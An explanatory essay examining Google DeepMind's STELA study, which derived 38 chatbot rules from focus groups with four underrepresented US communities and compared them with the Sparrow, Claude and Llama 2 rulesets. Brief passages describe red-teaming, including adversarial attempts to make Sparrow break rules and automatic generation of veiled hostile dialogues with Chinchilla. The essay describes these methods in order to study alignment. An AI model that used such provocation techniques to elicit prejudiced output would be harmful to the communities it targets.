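# STELA: Google DeepMind's study of chatbot rules drawn from underrepresented communities

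## What is STELA, and what gap was it meant to fill?

STELA, short for SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment, is a method for drawing up rules for chatbots from moderated group discussions with people whom AI developers seldom consult. Stevie Bergman, Nahema Marchal, John Mellor, Shakir Mohamed, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac devised it at Google DeepMind in London. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, who took part as women or as Latina/o/x, African American or Southeast Asian participants. The team derived 38 rules from the discussions. In *STELA*, published in *Scientific Reports* on 19 March 2024, they asked what harms people with a history of marginalisation see in dealing with AI chatbots, and how rules that come from such people differ from the rules AI developers write.

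The chatbots in question run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce language. Value alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in line with chosen human values and goals. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) point to an early use of the term in the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute issued in 2017, and then trace its use in research on language models. They quote a 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers that gives the practical reason for alignment. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model can be very good at prediction and still make up facts or produce abuse.

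Developers address the mismatch through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. According to Schwerzmann and Campolo, the named value guides people in producing the examples, which then change the model. Developers cannot write "be harmless" into the model as they would write a line of code. Somebody has to decide what the value is and what counts as an example of it. Bergman and her co-authors argue that research had concentrated on the technical question of how to get values into a system and had paid much less attention to whose values they were or ought to be.

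### How a written ruleset steers a chatbot

A ruleset is a written list of rules or principles that a developer wants a chatbot to follow. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Bergman and colleagues liken rulesets to the content moderation policies of social media companies. The researchers compared their own rules with three rulesets that developers published in 2022 and 2023 for the chatbots Sparrow, Claude and Llama 2. Each developer used its ruleset differently.

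Sparrow was a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke down three broad goals for it (to be helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. They kept each rule short and self-contained so that raters, the people who judged the chatbot's behaviour, could understand it quickly. A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a classifier, a second model that predicts whether a person would judge that a given rule had been broken.

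They then improved Sparrow by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and trains the model to produce more of those that score well. The scores came from the classifier's estimate of rule-breaking and a separate estimate of which answers raters preferred. When people later tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Of the 23 rules, the untrained baseline often broke those on helpfulness and correctness, but it rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it. The team therefore based the rules on harm on published research about online abuse, microaggressions and the risks of language models, and looked for failures afterwards. An in-house legal expert advised on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues did not aim for a complete list, and they wrote that theirs needed substantial expansion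 before any real-world use. They also said that "more participatory inputs from other stakeholders" would be critical, and Bergman's team quotes this remark. Gabriel, Isaac and Mellor co-wrote both papers, so STELA is partly an attempt by some of Sparrow's makers to gather the broader input that Sparrow lacked.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a model to judge harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites harmful content, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this several times with randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the model receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one according to a principle. These choices are used to train a preference model, which provides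 the scores for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were more helpful, but for harmlessness the only human guidance was the written principles and a few worked examples.

The wording reflects this use. One Claude principle in the STELA comparison is a question for a model comparing two answers: "Which of these responses indicates a preference for being obedient and less selfish?" A Sparrow rule, by contrast, is a command that a person can check against a single conversation.

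The 2022 experiment needed only about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues say in a footnote they chose "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles, and that developers should adapt them to where and how a model is used. The list that Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023 was longer, with 57 rules by the STELA team's count. According to Mobile World Live, a trade news outlet, Anthropic drew on the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and material from DeepMind, and added several points meant to encourage attention to non-Western perspectives. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the company chose principles like those of the Declaration because they enjoyed broad agreement and "were created in a participatory way". The Declaration was created that way, but decades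 before anyone could have been asked about chatbots.

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, fits less well with the other two systems. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes guidelines for human annotators, who wrote prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers, such as answers about crime, answers about hateful or harmful activities, or unqualified advice on subjects like medicine and law. At first the annotators also wrote safe answers for the model to imitate. Later they compared several of the model's answers and chose the safest according to the guidelines. These choices were used to train a safety reward model, which again supplied scores for reinforcement learning. The guidelines therefore influenced the model through people's judgements, roughly as Sparrow's rules did, though Sparrow's raters dealt with one rule at a time.

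It is less clear that these guidelines are the 11 rules in the STELA comparison. The appendix to *Llama 2* lists four things annotators must avoid: promoting crime, dangerous behaviour, abuse, and sexually explicit content. The Llama 2 rule that Bergman's team prints as an example is more specific, and covers weapons development, warfare, suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Nearly the same items appear in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which sets out what users may not do with the model. Researchers at Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, note in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that the risks Meta trained against correspond closely to the policy.

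At least some of the 11 rules, then, probably come from terms of use. If so, the comparison is lopsided, because a list of forbidden uses has little reason to mention tone or even-handedness. Meta's annotator guidelines did also describe a good answer, which should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then offer further information if possible.

None of the three rulesets is still in use. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a different kind of document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic now holds that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to behave well in unforeseen situations, though it keeps fixed prohibitions for a few high-stakes cases. The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on the new text.

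### Three approaches to alignment

Bergman and colleagues sort the existing methods into three approaches. In specification-based approaches, developers set the values in advance, as DeepMind did when it gave Sparrow's raters 23 rules to test. In inference-based approaches, the model instead learns values from people's choices or demonstrations. Anthropic's earlier assistant learned from crowdworkers who marked which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. Elicitation-based approaches begin by asking the public, or organisations that deal with the system, what they want from it. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could add their own.

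These categories overlap. Sparrow, for example, learned from raters' general preferences as well as from its rules, so it belongs in two of them. Specification and inference put values into a model, while elicitation identifies which values to put there, so a developer still has to train the model on the results by some other means. STELA used norm elicitation, which means finding out from people which rules of behaviour they think should apply. It produced a specification in the form of a written list of rules, but the team did not train a chatbot on it.

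A written list of rules is easier to examine than the human feedback used in training. That feedback typically consists of tens of thousands of individual judgements, and Bai and colleagues observe that no one can feasibly summarise what they add up to. With a list of 38 rules, anyone can read the whole list and object to a particular rule. But a list also has identifiable authors, and the STELA team criticised existing practice over who writes the rules.

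### The gap

Bergman and colleagues write that developers had put their rulesets together in four ways: consulting legal experts and specialists in relevant fields, adapting existing documents such as the UN Declaration, gathering public input, or, in some cases, following designers' instinct. Sparrow's legal adviser and Anthropic's "ad hoc" first principles broadly fit this description. The team found no process that deliberately centred marginalised communities.

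The STELA paper gives two reasons for thinking the omission serious. First, historically marginalised groups are exposed to harm from language models but rarely have a part in decisions about them. Earlier technologies in welfare administration, predictive policing and facial recognition often hit these groups hardest, and a growing body of research shows that language models also work less well for them. Second, values enter at every stage of development whether or not anyone chooses them. The paper warns that without deliberate effort by developers, a system may end up aligned with engineering goals such as speed and scale, or with the values of whichever group is dominant. When a company then deploys it among people who live differently from its designers, the difference in values can itself cause harm.

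The public-input exercise comes closest to a counterexample, since ordinary people did propose and vote on rules. Anthropic sought a sample roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. Such a sample is useful for learning what the country thinks but poor for learning what a small group thinks, because the group's members appear only in proportion to their numbers and their particular worries may attract few votes from anyone else. Voting on short statements also reveals little about people's reasons. STELA makes both criticisms of earlier participatory work on alignment, arguing that none of it explicitly centred marginalised communities and that most of it relied on forms of consultation that left little room for detailed, qualitative answers.

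Earlier work had already filled part of this gap. STELA cites a framework by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues that lets people develop algorithmic policies for their own communities. It also cites an experiment by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in which people chose principles for AI from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. STELA's claim to novelty rests on the combination of marginalised groups, live discussion and a resulting ruleset for chatbots.

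STELA's focus groups began in December 2022, three months after Sparrow's rules came out and just as Anthropic's paper on constitutional training was appearing. Claude's published list, Llama 2 and the public-input exercise followed in May, July and October 2023, after the last group had met. STELA therefore cannot have been designed as a reply to those three, even though the 2024 paper groups it with them.

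The team drew its methods from two older traditions. Participatory design involves the people who will live with a technology in shaping it, and treats their experience as a form of knowledge. Value-sensitive design, a related field, tries to establish what people value in a technology and to build accordingly. Researchers in that field had long used focus groups, structured interviews, citizens' juries and workshops, so Bergman and colleagues had already-tested methods available. They also adopted the warning that participation can be extractive, when a developer collects a community's ideas to improve products that chiefly benefit the developer. They add that technology companies commonly treat minority users as "edge cases".

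STELA used deliberative focus groups, moderated discussions in which participants give reasons for their views and respond to one another. Earlier research on deliberation led the researchers to expect that hearing other perspectives would help people understand their own preferences better, which surveys and votes seldom do. They built each group around a single community, a sociological term for people whose demographic, cultural or other ties give them a strong sense of collective identity. This definition fits some of the four communities more easily than others. Women in the United States, for example, are about half the population, and STELA acknowledges that all four communities are "large and multifaceted".

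## How did the researchers turn group discussions into rules?

Bergman and colleagues invented short dialogues between a user and a chatbot, then asked focus groups whether the chatbot had responded appropriately. They turned the participants' objections into rules and sent the rules to outside experts for review.

### Stage 1: making the dialogue samples

The team focused on toxic, harmful or hateful speech about the four communities, since reducing it was already a priority in safety testing and product policy. To avoid relying on their own ideas of what each community found offensive, the researchers recruited four experts through an outside network. The article is unclear about whether there were four in total or four per community. The experts included journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers who had worked on gender- or identity-based harm. Each listed themes and examples of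 hostile language about one community, such as calling Latina/o/x people "illegals" or implying that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene.

The researchers then generated dialogues on these themes with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They used automatic red teaming, which means using one chatbot to provoke another into bad behaviour. Chinchilla wrote both sides of each conversation, based on a theme and two or three examples. The researchers wanted borderline cases, so in most of the instructions they requested veiled or well-meaning remarks.

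Each theme produced hundreds of dialogues. The researchers shuffled them and read until they had at least one ambiguous dialogue per theme, neither obviously harmless nor very toxic, which gave them 6 to 10 for each session. They expected ambiguous cases to start a discussion and show where people drew the line. They thought that discussing harmless replies would waste participants' time, and they did not want to expose people to abuse without good reason. They also edited some samples by shortening them, combining two into one or softening the most toxic wording.

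The choice of dialogues limited what participants could object to. Nobody discussed an openly abusive reply, so participants had little occasion to ask for a rule against one, which affects any comparison with developers' rules. The choice also relied heavily on the researchers' judgement. The experts supplied the themes, but the researchers predicted which dialogues people would find ambiguous.

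Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, describe STELA as community evaluation of "researcher-curated dialogue samples along pre-defined themes" and list curated material among the ways researchers can unintentionally influence participants. In their own method, participants talk to a model themselves and label its behaviour in their own words. They tried this with a chatbot meant to help with history lessons, using one group of MIT students and one of professionals from India. The Indian participants asked about topics including colonial rule and Kashmir, and paid particular attention to religious and colonial bias.

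Because of that freedom, some early labels, such as "summary" and "introduction", expressed no value, and the researchers had to improve the training they gave participants. STELA's ready-made samples required no such training, and everyone in a session discussed the same exchanges.

### Stage 2: the focus groups

An outside firm recruited the 44 participants between November 2022 and January 2023: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. The researchers used purposive sampling, which means they selected people for particular characteristics rather than at random. Within each community, they wanted a mix of ages, household incomes and places of residence. Everyone had to speak fluent English, which made the sessions practical but excluded immigrants who speak little English and may have quite different problems with a chatbot.

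Each community had two sessions of four to six people, with different participants in each. Before a session, participants spent about half an hour on a survey that introduced chatbots and the study's purpose, then showed them the samples. They rated each exchange on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons in writing. They could skip any question. A 90-minute video discussion followed. Participants received $150 for the two hours. They identified themselves only by two letters, so neither the moderator nor the researchers knew their names.

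The moderator was a professional facilitator who knew about language models. After explaining how such chatbots work, the moderator took the group through the samples one at a time, asking people to explain their first ratings and add any thoughts prompted by others' comments. Participants rated each sample again at the end of its discussion, without seeing one another's ratings. Each group had at least six samples to cover, so it had no more than 15 minutes for each, and less after allowing for the introduction and closing conversation.

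In the first session for each community, the moderator also asked participants what the themes were missing, based on their own experience. The researchers added the answers to the experts' themes before preparing samples for the second session. Calling the themes "pre-defined" is therefore a little unfair, though the people who suggested a new theme didn't get to discuss the samples based on it.

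Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce society's power relations and shut out marginalised views. To prevent this, they suggest smaller sessions designed to bring out particular experiences. STELA used groups of this kind, so a Latina/o/x participant could object to a stereotype without first persuading people outside the community that it was one.

STELA held only two sessions with each community. *Experiences and lessons learned from community-engaged recruitment*, an account of a breast cancer study in New Jersey, cites an analysis of 40 focus groups by Guest and colleagues. They found that three groups were enough to identify the most common themes and that the discovery of new themes levelled off at four. By that standard, STELA's eight sessions should have picked up most concerns that all four communities shared, but two sessions could easily have missed a concern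 that mattered to only one.

Some specialists reject fixed numbers of this sort. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, argue that a small sample can be enough if the research question is narrow and participants have very specific knowledge of it. STELA's participants knew what prejudice against their own community looked like. But how a chatbot should behave is a broad question, and nine people can cover only a little of what Latina/o/x Americans might say about it.

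### Stage 3: from comments to 38 rules

Two researchers took detailed notes during the sessions. Each then went through the notes and transcripts alone and sorted participants' statements into four kinds: comments that a reply was appropriate, comments that it was inappropriate, suggestions for a better reply, and remarks about the session itself. They wrote provisional rules from the objections and suggestions. For instance, when one participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user.

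In that case the rule stays close to the comment. A dialogue from the Southeast Asian sessions required more interpretation. A user asks what a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley costs, and the chatbot gives figures for fees and living expenses. The user then mentions being from a rural part of Southeast Asia and asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that they would probably be eligible. But when the user adds that they have a computer science degree and five years' experience as a software engineer, the chatbot reverses itself and says that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged".

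Participants objected to the chatbot's reply even though the exchange contained no slur. One thought the chatbot should have said it was in no position to judge and directed the user to somebody who could assess the case properly. Another objection was that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion from very little information, which might affect what the user did next. "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat", a participant said, since cost could be a major consideration for someone thinking about further study.

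Under the team's scheme, the first of these comments is a suggestion for a better reply and the others are objections, so all of them could have produced provisional rules. Bergman and colleagues do not trace them to a particular rule. The comments would support a rule about assumptions, unqualified advice or admitting uncertainty, and may have contributed to all three. Without knowing which rules came from these comments, a reader cannot judge how much the researchers added in turning a complaint about one scholarship into an instruction for every conversation.

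The two authors then compared their lists and agreed on wording. They kept rules that only one of them had found, which made sense for a team that wanted to lose as little as possible. But it also means that one remark, noticed by one author, could become a rule with the same standing as a rule based on a complaint heard in every session. The article's main text describes no step for dropping or qualifying a rule when other participants had disagreed with the comment behind it.

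STELA gives no figure for how often the two authors agreed, which a reader used to quantitative research might object to. Nevedal and colleagues think such figures suit only highly structured analysis. They recommend that researchers talk through their differences until they reach a shared interpretation, which is roughly what the two authors did. A larger problem is that STELA doesn't weight the rules, so all 38 look equally well supported.

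Finally, the authors merged similar rules from different sessions. Their own example concerns assumptions:

| Community | Provisional rule |
|---|---|
| Latina/o/x | "Chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences" |
| Women | "Chatbot should not make too many assumptions of user or wants of user" |
| Southeast Asian | "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences" |

The merged rule forbids a chatbot from assuming "any qualities about the user", such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has stated them explicitly. It is clearer and stricter than any of the three original rules. The Southeast Asian version covered only preferences. The women's version objected to "too many" assumptions, so a chatbot could still guess that a person who asks for a ten-minute recipe is short of time. The merged rule forbids that guess. Nothing in the main text indicates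 that anyone asked the participants about the stricter rule, though they may well have been happy with it.

### Stage 4: two expert reviews

The researchers recognised that their reading of the transcripts was partly subjective, so they recruited four experts to check it. The experts had experience of qualitative research and identity-based harm, and knew how chatbots work. Each compared one community's rules with quotations from its participants, and commented on whether the rules were clear and faithful to what people had said.

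A second outside review covered the whole list, dealing with legal standards, human rights principles and good practice in trust and safety, the field that works to protect users of online services from abuse. The team left this feedback out of the published ruleset because the review was not meant to defer to participants' preferences. Bergman and colleagues say their consultations with experts revealed some tension between community rules and legal or human rights considerations, but they give no example in the main text. Leaving the feedback out kept the 38 rules closer to what participants wanted, though a company using them would still have to resolve those conflicts.

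The participants were the obvious people to ask whether the rules faithfully reflected their discussions, but the main text of the STELA paper doesn't report that the researchers asked them. In this step, called member checking, researchers return preliminary findings to the people they studied, who can then correct them. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* presents it as a widely respected way to make findings more trustworthy and to avoid extractive research, which the STELA team also worried about.

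Nevedal and colleagues argue that good qualitative research doesn't always need member checking, in which participants review the findings. They say that participants often struggle to recognise their views in pooled, anonymous results, and that going back over painful subjects can distress people. They prefer that researchers ask clarifying questions during the interviews, and STELA's moderator did ask people to explain themselves. These objections seem weaker here than in most studies, because a chatbot rule is one sentence in ordinary language and the team already sent participants an optional feedback survey after the sessions. Participants would also have to be asked whether they wanted a rule, since experts could not tell this by matching it to a quotation.

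### How deliberative and participatory was STELA?

Bergman and colleagues say their process was not fully deliberative, because they did not ask the groups to reach a consensus on how a chatbot should behave. They also say it was not fully participatory, since participants did not talk to the chatbot themselves, propose rules or have full control over the study's materials.

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, offer a scale for judging the second point. At the lowest level, designers consult people about their preferences. At the second, people deliberate about options that the designers have set. At the third, designers and participants collaborate on possible designs, and at the top, participants own the process and decide both how it runs and what it produces. STELA falls between the two lower levels. Its participants deliberated about chatbot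 replies that the researchers had chosen, but they could not deliberate about the rules because these did not exist until the sessions were over.

This was still more than many projects offer. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI design. In 68 of the projects, researchers gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 involved people only once. STELA's participants also met only once, but they heard one another's reasons and had a chance to reconsider.

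Deliberation has a narrower meaning as a research method than in everyday use. *Public and patient perspectives*, a study of the use of health data in Ontario, explains that participants in a deliberative focus group, unlike those in a conventional one, first receive balanced and comprehensive information about the topic. The Ontario researchers provided such information before each new theme. STELA's participants learned what chatbots are and how they work, but the main text of the STELA paper mentions no briefing on the drawbacks of the behaviour they might ask for. For example, a chatbot that never makes assumptions may have to ask a lot of tedious questions.

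A larger exercise run for Meta in October 2023 included this kind of briefing. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in four countries who weighed arguments for and against proposals for chatbots, questioned experts, and answered the same questions before and afterwards. Among the Americans, support for having a chatbot identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 33.6% to 19%, while support for occasional reminders and for a single notice at registration rose. Opinion barely changed on other questions. The organisers also surveyed 1,108 people who took no part in the discussions, to help separate the effects of the event from other changes in opinion.

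STELA's researchers also collected ratings before and after discussion. If all 44 participants rated six to nine samples twice, the team had roughly 260 to 400 pairs of ratings, but the main text reports none of them. The ratings could have shown which replies people judged more harshly or more leniently after discussion, and whether ratings within a group became more similar even though nobody had asked its members to agree.

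Even so, the ratings alone could not have isolated the effect of discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans for their views on a public policy before and after a period of preparation, and again after a discussion in groups of three. Before any discussion, 17.4% of those who had watched an irrelevant video changed their rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of those who had answered written questions about their own reasoning and 30.1% of those whom a chatbot had questioned about their views. After the discussion, the average total change was about the same in all three conditions.

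STELA's participants gave a first rating, wrote down their reasons, and rated again after the discussion. A change between the two ratings could have come from writing, from listening to others or from ordinary inconsistency. The written reasons offer a more direct test of the team's view that deliberation added context to the rules. The researchers could have compared them with the transcripts to see which objections people had before the discussion and which they first raised after hearing somebody else.

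## How did the communities' rules differ from the developers' rules, and why?

Impartiality was the most common theme in the STELA ruleset. It barely appeared in the three developer rulesets, which focused much more on preventing harm. Bergman and colleagues found this by sorting the rules in all four rulesets into ten categories and counting the rules in each.

### The ten labels

Two of the authors first looked for patterns in a subset of the pooled rules, instead of fixing the categories in advance. Their initial scheme had seven labels. They each applied it separately, discussed the rules they had labelled differently, and revised the scheme. They repeated this process until they had settled every disagreement, by which point they had dropped "Respectful" and added four labels.

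| Label | What such a rule tells a chatbot to do | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Stay neutral and unbiased | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Helpful | Give useful information that answers the question | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Considerate | Be polite and mindful of the user's feelings | 13 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Humble | Avoid unfounded assumptions and allow for uncertainty | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
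| Factual | Give correct information | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | Avoid abuse, threats, stereotypes and other harm | 25 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Honest | Avoid deceiving users, including about being a chatbot | 13 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Formal | Keep a professional distance | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rights-respecting | Uphold human rights, including privacy | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deferential | Put humanity's interests first and not seek power | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
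| **Total labels** | | 82 | 24 | 15 | 47 |
| **Number of rules** | | 57 | 23 | 11 | 38 |

The published table has a 9 beside STELA's 0.0% for Rights-respecting, but the 9 must be a misprint, because the column adds up to 47 only if that entry is 0.

A rule can carry several labels, and the paper's percentages are shares of labels, not of rules. All 11 of Llama 2's rules are labelled Harmless, but the Harmless share is 73% because those rules carry 15 labels in total. Ten of STELA's rules are labelled Impartial, which is 26% of its rules but 21% of its labels.

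Sparrow's list emphasizes harm more than Claude's by share of labels (37.5% to 30.5%), but less by share of rules (39% to 44%), because Claude's rules carry more labels each. The main contrast between STELA's rules and the developers' appears by both measures. Only 13% of STELA's rules carry the Harmless label, compared with at least 39% in each developer list, while no developer list has more than 4% of its rules under Impartial.

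Part of that contrast depends on how the researchers separated two labels, Rights-respecting and Impartial. They define Rights-respecting to include freedom from discrimination, and they report that the Claude and Llama 2 rules cover this and the right "to be treated equally to others". Neither list has any rules with the Impartial label. Yet their example of an Impartial rule, which comes from STELA, forbids a chatbot to show prejudice against or preference for people because of their race, ethnicity, culture or religion. Anthropic could fairly say that its own list already covered much of this.

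The rest of the Impartial category, on slanted answers and taking sides, looks more distinctive. One STELA rule is that a chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues, but say clearly when the facts support one side much more strongly.

The counts would also have been more convincing if people with no stake in STELA had sorted the rules. The two authors who did the sorting could probably tell which list a rule came from, since many of Claude's principles are phrased as a choice between responses, though nothing suggests that they favoured their own list.

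### What participants asked for

The counts show little about what people meant by a helpful or factual answer, so the researchers also compared the wording of the rules and went back to the transcripts. All four communities wanted chatbots to support factual claims with citations, data or links. One participant complained that a reply was "not saying why" and said the chatbot should have been able to find a statistic online. Sparrow's rule was less demanding: "Only make statements that could plausibly be true".

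Participants also wanted context. In a dialogue from the African American sessions, a user asks why African Americans are underrepresented in tech. The chatbot attributes this to the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to computers and the internet, and says African Americans are less likely to have access "due to socio-economic factors". One participant called the answer "partly correct" but said it ignored the fact that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". Every sentence of the reply may have been accurate, but the participant objected that it left out what governments had done to cause the gap.

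Sparrow's rules on helpfulness are mostly about giving relevant, concise and coherent answers, and by that standard the reply was fairly good. Several STELA rules would require more of it. Under these rules, a chatbot should point out when an issue is nuanced, direct users to "useful external resources" and give some reason to trust the sources it quotes. A chatbot can't always do all this and stay concise, so a developer who adopted both lists would have to decide which rules take priority.

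Women objected to a different omission. In their dialogue, a user asks why there is a wage gap between men and women in the same job. The chatbot answers that women often take time out to have children and so progress more slowly. When the user asks why that should be a woman's responsibility, the chatbot says the responsibility is shared but women have to take time off after a birth. Participants said this might be accurate overall but excluded women who can't have children or choose not to.

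STELA discusses this example as a matter of consideration, but the explanation was also incomplete. Time off for childbirth cannot account for lower pay among women who have no children, so a more considerate answer would also have been more accurate. Several participants insisted that consideration should never come at the expense of the truth. Claude's list had more than twice as many Considerate labels as STELA's, but its rules focused more on cultural sensitivity and on not offending non-Western audiences.

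In the Latina/o/x sessions, participants worried about chatbots that emphasize the negative side of minority cultures. One imagined asking about the United States and being told that it was the world's most powerful country but had "a reputation for gun violence". The participant said such an answer would be very strange, to make the point that other cultures do get answers like it. Impartiality in this sense means describing every culture by the same standard, which is different from staying out of political arguments.

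Nearly all the communities also disliked chatbots that sounded too certain about complex social or political topics, or that guessed at a user's background or intentions. The developers' rules for Sparrow included a similar one against making assumptions about the user, but it allowed "conclusions supported by the dialogue", whereas STELA's merged rule requires an explicit statement from the user.

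The rulesets overlap most on advice. Rules against harmful or unqualified recommendations, such as medical or legal advice, appear across them, and STELA's participants mainly added reasons. Southeast Asian and female participants doubted that a chatbot could advise anyone on financial aid or a career without a deep understanding of that person's circumstances, particularly if the person belonged to a minority. But under another STELA rule, a chatbot should give "specific and practical guidance" when a user asks for advice. STELA acknowledges such tensions between some of its rules.

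### Differences between the communities

The authors also counted labels for each community separately:

| Label | African American | Southeast Asian | Latina/o/x | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
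| **Total** | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 |

These columns add up to 99 labels, compared with 47 for the final ruleset, probably because a rule found in several communities counts once for each of them here but only once after merging. If so, merging reduced the label counts for the themes on which people agreed most. Factual fell from 14 labels to 5. Helpful had more labels than Impartial before merging (20 to 18) but fewer afterwards (9 to 10). Impartial therefore ranks first in the STELA ruleset partly because participants expressed it in more varied ways.

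All four communities wanted chatbots to be accurate, cite sources, and avoid personal opinions, stereotypes, prejudice and assumptions about users. Other rules came from only one community. Latina/o/x participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants objected to inferring race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants objected to language that denigrates a group's culture or customs.

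Bergman and colleagues also describe what each community emphasised, but the numbers are too small to support these comparisons. In a column of 21 labels, one label is nearly five percentage points. The researchers write that the African American groups produced more rules on helpfulness and humility than the others. But those groups led on humility by one label, and on helpfulness they had fewer labels than the Southeast Asian groups and a smaller share than the Latina/o/x groups.

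The widest gap in percentage points is in consideration, where women have four labels and Latina/o/x participants have none. If those four labels were assigned at random between the two groups, all four would go to the same group about one time in nine. With eight kinds of label and six pairs of communities to compare, we would expect a few gaps of that size by chance.

The communities also discussed different dialogues. The experts' themes for the Latina/o/x sessions already included the word "illegals", so a rule about "illegal aliens" from those sessions is unsurprising. Southeast Asian participants discussed a chatbot that gave bad advice about a scholarship, and their groups produced the most labels for helpfulness. The researchers would have had to show all four communities the same dialogues to separate the communities' priorities from the effect of what they were shown.

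### Why did the lists differ?

Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the goals AI developers consider important often reflect their own perspectives and their organisations' needs, which can differ a good deal from those of the general population.

STELA says that participants' reasons "can only be conjectured", but suggests that people in the communities wanted from chatbots what others had often denied them. Women and people of colour in the United States, it says, routinely find that others play down their experiences or doubt their knowledge. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a source of knowledge. People who have often experienced it may be especially keen for chatbots not to repeat it. STELA also notes a resemblance between the communities' rules and the ethics of care, an approach to moral philosophy that starts from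 the needs and circumstances of particular people.

The first suggestion fits the digital-divide dialogue very well, because the participant supplied knowledge that the chatbot had left out. It is less clear why people with this history would trust authoritative sources so much, since those sources can also overlook their experience. The comparison with the ethics of care is weaker. The founders of that approach often criticised moral theories that made impartiality central, so it fits participants' wish for context better than their insistence on impartiality.

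The study's design suggests two further explanations, though neither is a finding of the paper. One is that participants mostly talked about what the researchers showed them, which was veiled hostility towards their own community. None of the samples printed in the paper shows a chatbot revealing someone's medical history or resisting human control. Even the moderator's question about missing themes referred to a set of dialogues on hostile speech. The zeros for human rights and deference are therefore poor evidence that participants cared little about either. The 44 participants came from groups that predictive policing and facial recognition have often harmed, so they probably had views on privacy.

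The study also ran its sessions only with underrepresented communities. To show that a history of marginalisation explains their emphasis on impartiality, the researchers would have needed to run the same sessions with other groups, such as white men or AI developers. Without that comparison, the result could just as well reflect a difference between people who use chatbots and people who build them. Anthropic's 2023 public constitution gives some reason to suspect this, since it came from a broad sample of Americans and also includes a principle in favour of balanced and objective information.

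Bergman and colleagues don't claim that their rules are exhaustive, and they accept that gaps were inevitable with so few participants and pre-selected dialogues. They defend the study as qualitative research, which aims for detailed insight instead of statistical replication. They argue that its rigour came from systematic coding, checks on agreement between coders and outside review. They expect individual views to vary if others repeat the exercise, but think that other researchers could confirm or complicate the core concerns, especially those that several groups shared.

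This is a reasonable defence of the themes that came up in all four communities, but a weaker defence of the contrast with developers. That contrast is a claim about relative emphasis, which STELA supports with percentages. Careful coding can't make up for topics that never came up or groups that never took part.

### Do the contrasts still hold?

The comparison covered three developers, but not OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2024, two months after the STELA paper appeared, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its default behaviours included "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary".

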